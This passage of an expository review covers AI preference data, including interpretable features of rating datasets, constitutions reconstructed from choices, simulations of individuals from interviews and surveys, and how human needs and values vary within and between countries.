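Because the features come from the replies alone, developers can see what they could learn from a dataset before they pay anyone to rate it. If both replies in every pair are equally secular, no number of ratings will show whether people prefer secular answers. In PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested topics, the replies came from 21 models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values, one model wrote four replies that expressed different values, and those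 replies varied much more in content.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer. The table lists some of the features they found in five of these datasets. For each feature, it shows the percentage-point difference in a reply's chance of being preferred when the feature is present, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning |
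|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
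| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers encouragement or anecdotes instead of guidance | +10 |

To measure how much these features explain, the researchers compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 across the five datasets in the table, and the reward model averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena. Part of the gap may arise because the features describe only the replies, and a good answer to one question can be a bad answer to another.

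Another test used 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment in which raters had explained their choices in writing. The autoencoder had never processed these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of them agreed with at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore correspond to something that raters mention, but many explanations match even random features, and about 40% matched none of the active ones. In one mismatch, a rater praised a plot outline for being the most structured. The outline gave each part of the story a number of minutes, and the strongest feature was about time management.

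Inverse Constitutional AI did less well than Movva and colleagues' own method when they compared the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles also missed the preference against refusals on LMArena. They tended to be broader, such as answering the question with specifics, and they predicted choices better on one safety dataset. The methods seem to complement each other, since each found patterns the other missed.

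### Acting on a description

LMArena users voted against refusals even when the request was toxic and the other chatbot had complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons where this refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a standard set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, so it no longer systematically favoured the unsafe answer. Its other scores did not change significantly. The same correction changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots, moving 16 of 30 by at least 50 Elo points.

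The researchers' method revealed that LMArena users preferred the unsafe replies, but it could not show that the users were mistaken. The researchers overruled them on the basis of a normative assumption. Describing the users' preference in words makes such an assumption easier to discuss, because people can read the description and argue about whether a model should learn that preference.

Named features also let developers choose what to personalise. In Community Alignment, the preference that varied most between raters was for lists over paragraphs. Most raters liked lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues let a model learn this one preference for each rater and kept everything else the same for everyone. After training on 16 of a rater's conversations, the model's score for predicting that rater's other choices rose by about 1.1%. This gain is small, and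 a system that personalised everything might well achieve more. But it might also learn a user's politics and start to supply opinions the user agrees with, which a system that personalises only layout cannot do.

### When a correlation looks like a value

In Community Alignment, a reply that emphasised sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that the replies had brought up sustainability where it was not relevant. The result doesn't necessarily mean that the raters cared little about the environment, and 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Someone who asks for a quick pasta recipe and gets a paragraph on food miles may well choose the other reply and still worry about the climate.

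Irrelevance may not explain the whole effect. The dislike was among the preferences that varied most between raters, and it differed significantly by country and political views. If raters were only rejecting answers that missed the point, their politics should have made little difference. The figure of −34 probably reflects both a complaint about relevance, which most raters shared, and some disagreement about the environment.

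If sustainability appears more often in losing replies than in winning ones, a reward model can learn from these data to penalise the subject, whatever the raters' reasons were. It might then do so even where sustainability matters, for example when someone asks which heating system to install. A developer who had only the reward model's scores would have little reason to suspect this, but one who had the list of features could look up the comparisons behind the penalty.

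Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found what looks like the same error in finished reward models. They gave ten openly available models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. For some models, that meant about 256,000 words, fragments of words and symbols. One model gave "homosexuals" a lower score than "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minorities appear disproportionately in unsafe replies that raters rejected, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves. If so, raters' objections to abuse taught the models to penalise mentions of the people it targets. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not trace the scores to particular training examples.

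### Letting people correct the description

The person who made a choice is well placed to notice when a model has misinterpreted it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a method that shows people a model's inferences and lets them edit those inferences. It also restricts what the model can infer. In their example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she likes small classes, and nobody would guess that she likes names early in the alphabet. A standard preference model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for her choice.

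The method takes its common sense from a language model. The program picks pairs of options, such as two films, and the language model lists reasons for choosing each, without being given anyone's choices. It then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" or "action intensity", and compares options on each dimension to give them scores. A regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches each set of scores. A person's preferences then become a short list of weights, one for each dimension. The list of dimensions is a normative assumption, since it determines in advance what can count as a reason, and it may contain the language model's biases.

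People can correct the weights as they go along. After someone picks a film, the program displays the three most relevant inferences, for example that the person loves emotional depth. In one version of the method, the person keeps or deletes each inference. In another, the person changes its strength on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program then looks for the weights θ that minimise

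penalty for mispredicted choices + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ stands for the weights that the person's corrections imply. The middle term keeps the weights small. The last term pulls them towards the corrections, and μ sets how hard. If μ is 0, the program ignores the corrections and learns from the choices alone.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices. For the group that only made choices, the researchers compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the embeddings. For the two groups that also gave corrections, they compared models with and without those corrections. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices not used to fit the model. It also shows which summary of their preferences people favoured,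 on a six-point scale where positive numbers mean they preferred the summary from the model that used corrections.

| Addition to the model | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Summary, dilemmas | Summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 | – | – |
| Keeping or deleting inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Changing their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

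All of these results except the −0.7 are statistically significant. The named dimensions made the largest difference, but that comparison was with random directions, which are a weak baseline. The named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as a stronger baseline, the ten directions along which the options differ most. Using readable dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy compared with using the same number of unreadable ones. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more.

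A description can feel right to the person it describes without being more accurate. For films, people who kept or deleted inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary, although their edits had not improved the predictions at all. The comparison isn't perfect, because people judged summaries made with the settings used during the experiment, while the researchers calculated accuracy with settings they tuned afterwards. In the dilemmas experiment they had set μ to 2, but the later analysis favoured values between 0.01 and 1, which means the program had given people's corrections too much weight relative to their choices.

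It is also unclear how well the method would work for chatbots. The researchers applied it to chatbot replies but didn't test the result on people. The 15 dimensions it found captured about 6% of the variation between replies, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. People already have words for what they like in films, and they may find it harder to say what they want from an answer.

### Principles still need someone to apply them

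A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose a judge uses a constitution that favours kinder, shorter and more direct replies. For the panicking speaker, the warm reply is kinder, but the blunt one is shorter and more direct. The judge would choose the blunt reply if it went by the majority of principles, but the warm one if it gave kindness priority. A language model that reads the whole list might choose either, and the list doesn't specify which choice is correct.

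In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used six language models to extract constitutions, or lists of principles, from three datasets, then applied each constitution in several ways. A language model that read the whole list chose the same reply as a simple majority vote of the principles in only 73.4% of comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. The language model matched the raters' choices 64.5% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 60.7% of the time. Since both methods used the same principles, the extra accuracy must have come from the language model's own sense of which principles matter and what they leave out. The constitution therefore doesn't fully explain the language model's choices.

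Writing out the missing rule in full can defeat the purpose of a short list of principles. One readable format is a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time until it reaches an answer. With 31 principles, a tree needs only 63 endpoints if the rule is to follow the most important principle that applies, but at least 2^15, or 32,768, if the rule is a majority vote. A majority vote can still be stated in a sentence, but people may weigh their principles in ways that are neither a vote nor a fixed order, and nobody has found a compact way to write those down.

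Better principles reduce the problem. Clifford and colleagues propose a procedure called ICAI+, which tests candidate principles early on a small sample and drops the weak ones. When a principle is only moderately accurate, the program shows a language model cases where the principle worked and cases where it failed, and asks for a clearer version. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, although the margins of error, about four points on each figure, overlap. The majority vote now matched 64.6% of the raters' choices and the language model matched 65.5%, so the transparent method was nearly as accurate. The two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of comparisons.

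Language models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 72% of the time. The same model, asked twice, gave the same answer 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues emphasise the gap between these figures, which suggests that models interpret the words differently. But the 80.5% figure is also troubling, because much of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same model. ICAI+ did not noticeably help with either problem. The experiments used older models and small versions of newer ones, and stronger models may be more consistent.

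### Explaining a dataset, a person and humanity

Claims about a dataset are the easiest to support. Anyone with the LMArena data can check whether users voted against refusals, and a developer can act on the answer without knowing why. Even so, a dataset may have no single correct description. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and Clifford and colleagues found that different models sometimes extracted different principles from one dataset and predicted the choices about equally well.

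A claim about one person's values needs stronger evidence. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions of three principles each for two LMArena users, one from nine choices and the other from twelve. Each constitution improved predictions for its own user but transferred poorly to the other. But the researchers had so few choices that none were left for testing the principles. A principle that picked replies at random would match at least eight of nine choices about once in 51 tries, so a search through dozens of candidates could easily find one that fits by luck. Findeis and colleagues warn against claiming that a constitution reconstructs a person's "true reasoning process", and their software displays a similar warning.

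Asking the person helps but isn't conclusive. Movva and colleagues cite a well-known 1977 psychology paper on how poorly people describe their own reasoning, and the film experiment showed that people can approve of a summary that predicts no better. Stronger evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. If a model describes a woman as disliking sustainability advice, a researcher could offer her pairs of replies that differ only in whether they include such advice, on questions where it is relevant and questions where it isn't. If she rejects the advice only where it is irrelevant, she prefers relevant answers, and the model has wrongly described that preference as a view about the environment.

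Nobody has yet explained the values of humanity in this way, and the existing datasets contradict one another. Flippant jokes make a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues also included only English conversations. Reward models differ too. When Christian and colleagues used reward models to score one-word answers to an odd question, one model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" highly. Some of the difference came from the language models that the reward models were built on, so a reward model's apparent values come partly from its earlier training. These one-word rankings are a poor guide to how a reward model scores ordinary conversations.

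Written dilemmas offer a broader view, because people who ask for advice describe what they stand to gain and lose. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option in 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. For someone deciding between a city and a small town, it named fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%, but they had not named the values independently. The labels included 2,288 different values, which the team grouped in stages into four: growth, security, achievement and connection with others. These resemble the main groups in Shalom Schwartz's well-known theory of human values. The resemblance is encouraging, but GPT-4o may have learned the theory from its training text.

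The study assumes that each option has one main value behind it, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It also identifies which values are at stake in a decision, but not how the person ranks them. Two people may both care about fulfilment and stability, yet moving to the city could be right for only one of them. The three language models that the researchers asked to choose between the options all favoured growth over connection with others. A model that fills the gaps in somebody's constitution could introduce the same preference.

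## How well can AI predict what a particular person wants?

Given a long interview and a set of survey answers, a current language model can predict a person's other survey answers about nine-tenths as well as the person can reproduce them when asked again. Much of that accuracy comes from information about how most people answer. Information about the individual has so far added little to predictions of answers to unfamiliar questions or decisions about real money.

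### What counts as a good prediction

People don't always give the same answer twice. Someone who calls herself "very happy" in June may tick "pretty happy" two weeks later, though nothing in her life has changed. A model can't be expected to match answers that the person wouldn't repeat, so researchers divide its accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matches / share of answers the person repeats

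If a person repeats 80% of the answers and the model matches 68%, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. Someone who says yes at random nine times in ten gives the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time. A model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 110% (90/82). The bottom of the scale needs even more careful interpretation, because a model with no information about a person can still score well on questions that most people answer alike.

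### Simulations built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on subjects such as race and policing, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The participants then took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

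To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The simulations matched 69% of the participants' survey answers. The participants themselves repeated 81% of their answers, so the simulations' normalised accuracy was 85% (69/81). Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 71%.

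In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study. They switched to Claude Opus 5.5, dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, and added simpler predictions for comparison. The last two columns below are calculated from the first. The last column rates each method on a scale from predicting the most common answer (0%) to matching the person's own consistency (100%).

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
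|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and surveys, with a smaller model fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predictions from demographics reach a normalised accuracy of 76%, only slightly better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview adds knowledge of the individual, and the model doesn't need the whole interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the simulations still matched 67.1% of answers.

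In games such as one where a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger, by contrast, the prompted simulations were about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everybody. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed by between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever information they had, and the average missed by 0.28. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

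Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A larger set of tests produced much weaker results. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. An earlier study of the same twins had reported a relative accuracy of 88%, but had not compared them with simulations given only demographics. Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or accept an algorithm in hiring.

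They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that is one point off scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers on each outcome, which shows whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
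| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over no personal information, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Only a small part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in people's own answers. Even if only half of the variation in those answers were stable, the standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.20 to about 0.28.

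Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both. Better-informed twins might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the two people are now ranked correctly. That is enough to decide whom to offer help first, but not to answer on either person's behalf.

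The two research groups disagree about whether rich data makes a simulation resemble the person it represents. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to the real person's. Park and colleagues ran a similar test and found the opposite when simulations had both interviews and surveys. Those simulations matched the person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. A weaker model probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Peng and colleagues saw little improvement when they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of questions probably matters more. An interview about someone's life and politics covers many of the same topics as the General Social Survey, whereas the 19 new studies often asked about things that were barely covered in the twins' data. The poor results on economic games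 also fit this explanation.

For chatbots, the most useful test would be to predict which reply a particular user will prefer, but few datasets follow one person through many choices. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, worked around this with over 1.3 million examples, mostly from Reddit. Given two past interactions, their model predicted the preferred reply 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Competing methods scored 51% with 16 interactions. The "users" were composites that the researchers assembled from different people's posts that seemed to show similar preferences, so the result shows little about how well the method would predict one real person's preferences.

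### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A model can describe a population accurately while being wrong about many of its members, because errors about individuals cancel out. In a town where 60 out of 100 people support a new bus lane, a model that assigns "yes" to 60 people at random would get the level of support exactly right, but on average it would be correct about only 52 individuals (36 supporters and 16 opponents). A model that answers "yes" for everybody would be correct about 60 individuals, but it would wrongly predict unanimous support.

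*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system built without interviews or individual training records. On new questions, about 5% of its predicted answers would have had to move to a different option to match the real distribution. For Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, the figure was about 3%. Such a system could help a government estimate support for a policy, but it cannot identify which citizens support it.

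Simulations of groups also tend to make people seem too similar. Pew Research Center reported in 2026 that AI estimates reproduce group stereotypes, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Adding data about individuals doesn't necessarily fix this. In the digital-twin studies, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of twins based on demographics alone than to those of the people they were meant to simulate. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A service that relied on them would therefore tend to work worst for people who differ from the typical respondent.

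### Short descriptions of a person's values

Long transcripts are expensive to collect and hard for anyone to check. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested whether a short text could replace them. One language model reads some of a rater's past judgements, for example on which comments are toxic, and writes a profile describing the values that might explain them. A second model reads only this profile and predicts the rater's other judgements. Each profile describes one rater, whereas the named preference features in the previous section describe a dataset.

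To measure what the summary loses, the researchers compared how much each kind of information reduces the second model's average penalty for wrong predictions:

share kept = (penalty with no information − penalty with profile) / (penalty with no information − penalty with examples)

For example, if the penalty were 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the full examples and 0.85 with the profile, the examples would reduce it by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile would keep 75% of the examples' benefit. On the four large datasets, the real profiles kept more than 70%. That figure is a share of the examples' benefit, not the share of a person's judgements that the profiles predicted. A profile can therefore keep more than 70% and still reveal little about a rater, if the examples themselves reveal little.

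Profiles were more predictive than demographics on four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation is a strong predictor. Using both generally gave the best predictions.

Many raters also resemble one another in ways that demographics miss. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into groups that each shared one profile. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information about raters for toxicity ratings and 51% for political opinions. With eight groups, predictions on these two datasets were about as good as with a separate profile for everyone. Raters were harder to group by their judgements about hate speech and moral dilemmas. For some tasks, a system may therefore need to know only which group someone belongs to, which requires less private information than a full individual profile.

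Standard training may make individuals harder to simulate. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that current instruction tuning weakens a model's ability to adopt different people's subjective judgements. Base models are better at this but worse at following instructions. The dissertation proposes a different form of tuning that improves both abilities.

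### Centaur and the psychology of choice

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of decision. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to replace these with a single model of human choice. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

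They tested Centaur on participants it had not trained on, giving it each person's earlier choices in an experiment and asking it to predict the next one. Its average penalty, again −log of the probability given to the actual choice, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised psychological models. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

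Centaur also predicted people's choices better than the alternatives when the story around a task changed. It had been trained on a version about spaceships looking for treasure, and other researchers had retold the task with magic carpets. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain its accuracy. But Centaur is mainly a model of how people in general behave in experiments, and it learns about an individual only from the choices in its prompt. When Peng and colleagues used it to build digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, possibly because it is built on an older Llama model or because of the format of the questions.

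Centaur's critics mostly accept its predictions and dispute what they show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought and the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring similar mental processes from similar behaviour. In Centaur's favour, Binz and colleagues found that its internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing one of the tasks. But a correlation with brain activity does not identify the steps a person takes to reach a decision.

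### What a correct prediction leaves open

A model can correctly predict a person's answer from their circumstances without knowing anything about their values. Park and colleagues give the example of a survey question about whether the participant has a supervisor at work. The interview never covers this, but the participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model reasonably infers that a full-time student probably has no job.

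Value profiles come closer to describing a person's reasons, but researchers also score them by how well they predict the person's ratings. As with constitutions, several profiles may fit the same ratings equally well. For example, someone who marks jokes about Christians as toxic may be a devout Christian or may dislike mockery of any group.

Even the errors are hard to interpret. Digital twins tended to correctly answer factual questions that their owners got wrong, including questions about fees and surcharges. If a twin objects to a hidden fee and its owner doesn't, the twin may be answering as the owner would after reading the small print, or it may be giving the base model's default response. Either way, it mispredicts the owner's answer, but in the first case it might be a better guide to what the owner wants. These studies can't separate the two cases because they compare predictions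 with what people answered or chose, not with what they would endorse on reflection.

Accurate prediction can still help researchers look for the reasons behind people's choices. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between products rated by several experts, some more reliable than others. A language model had proposed that people switch between counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this theory did not. In these cases, people had often picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules. The new model predicted choices as well as Centaur and was still simple enough to understand.

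## How much do people's needs differ, and can everyone be made glad on net?

People share most of their basic needs but need very different amounts of each. Where researchers have measured preferences across the world, most of the variation lies between people in the same country. A single arrangement will therefore leave many people with some need unmet. It may still make most of them better off overall, depending on how much each unmet need hurts them and whether the arrangement can adapt to the individual.

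A person is glad on net when the gains from an arrangement outweigh its losses by that person's own judgement, compared with what the person would have had otherwise. In symbols, person i is glad on net if

N_i = gains to i − losses to i > 0

Everyone is glad on net only if each person's N_i is positive. A gain in the total is a weaker condition, because only the sum of the N_i has to be positive. Suppose a town replaces three small libraries with one large one. Ana and Ben live nearby and gain 10 each, while Carl, who can't drive, loses 5. The total rises by 15, but Carl is not glad. Calculating that total also requires someone to decide that a point of Ana's gain is worth as much as a point of Carl's loss, whereas we can find out whether Carl is glad just by asking him.

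Compensation can turn a gain in the total into a gain for everybody. If Ana and Ben each give up 3 points to pay for taxis worth 6 points to Carl, the three end up with gains of 7, 7 and 1. Some economists count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, even if they don't, but Carl is glad only if Ana and Ben actually pay.

### Why the middle is a poor guide

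Averages hide people whose needs are unusually small or large, so percentiles are more helpful. About 10% of people need less than someone at the 10th percentile, and about 90% need more. In a hypothetical care home, the resident at the 10th percentile wants 1 hour of company a day, the one at the 50th wants 4 and the one at the 90th wants 8. The table shows what happens if the home schedules the same number of hours for everyone.

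| Hours scheduled | Resident who wants 1 | Resident who wants 4 | Resident who wants 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suited | 3 too few | 7 too few |
| 4 | 3 too many | Suited | 4 too few |
| 8 | 7 too many | 4 too many | Suited |

Four hours suits the resident in the middle exactly. But if the home has 100 residents, about ten want an hour or less and about ten want eight or more, so the schedule is wrong by at least three hours for about 20 people. It is even further off for those below the 5th percentile or above the 95th. In a world of eight billion people, each of these two groups has about 400 million members.

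Some needs are easier to meet because providing too much does no harm. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), a report for the US Air Force, gives the example of a doorway. If the doorway is only as high as the average man, about half of all men have to stoop. A doorway high enough for men of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of Air Force men through without stooping, and the shorter ones lose nothing. The care home could treat company the same way by keeping a common room open for eight hours and letting residents leave when they have had enough. That would suit all three residents in the table, provided that the quiet ones really can leave and that enough people stay for the sociable ones to talk to.

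### Suiting people on ten needs at once

An arrangement that suits most people on each need can still fail most people on at least one. Suppose that it suits the middle 80% on each of ten needs, and that the needs are independent, so that knowing how much company someone wants gives no clue to how much sleep they need. The share of people it suits on all ten is then

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. If the needs were instead perfectly correlated, the same people would miss out every time and the arrangement would suit 80% on everything. The average number of failures doesn't depend on the correlation. With ten needs and a 20% failure rate on each, it is always two per person.

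Daniels made a similar calculation with the measurements of 4,063 Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as "approximately average" on each if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that holds roughly the middle 25% to 30% of men. He then removed everyone outside the range for height, then everyone outside the range for chest circumference, and so on. The last column below, calculated from his figures, shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been independent.

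| Measurements applied | Last one added | Men remaining | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| 2 | Chest | 302 | 266 |
| 3 | Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| 5 | Trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| 7 | Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Tall men tend to have long arms, so at most stages more men remained than if the measurements were independent. Even so, none of the 4,063 men was average on all ten measurements. Daniels also looked at 100 further measurements of one of the last two men remaining, and only 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population.

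Human needs are probably correlated too, so the 11% figure is likely too low. Daniels's result also depends on his narrow ranges. It shows that hardly anyone is average in every way, and he wanted designers to stop assuming otherwise, but it doesn't show that wider ranges would exclude nearly everybody. He advised designers to plan for a range of sizes, and to ask the Air Force's body-measurement specialists for a custom solution when several dimensions mattered at once.

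Being suited on all ten needs is also a much stricter standard than being glad on net. In the independent case, if each need the arrangement meets adds 1 point for a person and each one it fails subtracts 2, anyone with three or fewer failures comes out ahead, which is about 88% of people. If each failure subtracts 4 points instead, only people with at most one failure come out ahead, about 38%, even though the arrangement fails the same people on the same needs. Someone trying to make everyone glad should therefore worry most about the failures that hurt most, such as leaving a person without sleep or company, even if they affect few people.

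### Differences within and between countries

The best worldwide evidence on differences concerns economic preferences, which are not the same as needs. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports on the Global Preference Survey, in which 80,000 people in 76 countries answered the same questions in 2012. To measure patience, for example, interviewers asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. They raised or lowered the later payment over five questions to find where each person would switch. They also asked how willing people were in general to give something up now for a later benefit. The researchers had selected the questions that best predicted choices in experiments with real rewards.

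Average patience was highest in the United States, Canada and Australia as a group and lowest in South America, a gap of almost one worldwide standard deviation. But people within each country differed much more than countries did.

| Preference | Share of variation between countries | Share within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 88.0% |
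| Taking risks | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 93.0% |

Given these figures, an AI would gain little by fitting its behaviour to a user's nationality. If it guessed that every user was as patient as the average person in their country, its typical error would be only about 7% smaller than if it used the world average for everybody. Some of the variation within countries is noise, because people answer survey questions inconsistently. But if only 60% of the total variation in patience were stable, the share between countries would rise from 13.5% to 22.5%, so most of the stable variation would still be within countries.

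### What people want from an AI

Similar differences appear when people choose between chatbot replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Most came with replies at opposite ends of one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy). Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked a favourite from a balanced reply, a language model's default answer and the two opposed replies.

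In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, every model's answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards the traditional and survival ends.

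Some of the variation among people is probably due to chance. A participant's score on each dimension rests on only about seven prompts, while each model answered all of them, so people's averages would vary more than the models' even if everyone had the same tastes. But chance can't explain why the models all ended up in one corner. If a bereaved person writes to a chatbot and would like to hear about the support of their faith, all these models would tend to give the wrong kind of reply.

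Uniform replies also make it harder to learn what people want, because people can't choose a reply they aren't shown. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four replies to a prompt in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When they asked a model for four replies that represented diverse values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, which is also the source of the finding that some raters dislike lists. The dataset is separate from the survey and contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries.

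People also differ in how they describe a good AI. The PRISM project asked its 1,500 participants to write a few sentences instructing an AI how to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. The table shows some of their counts.

| What the AI should do | Asked for it | Mixed or unclear | Asked for the opposite |
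|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Be helpful, friendly or caring | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Adapt to the user or the situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Behave like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
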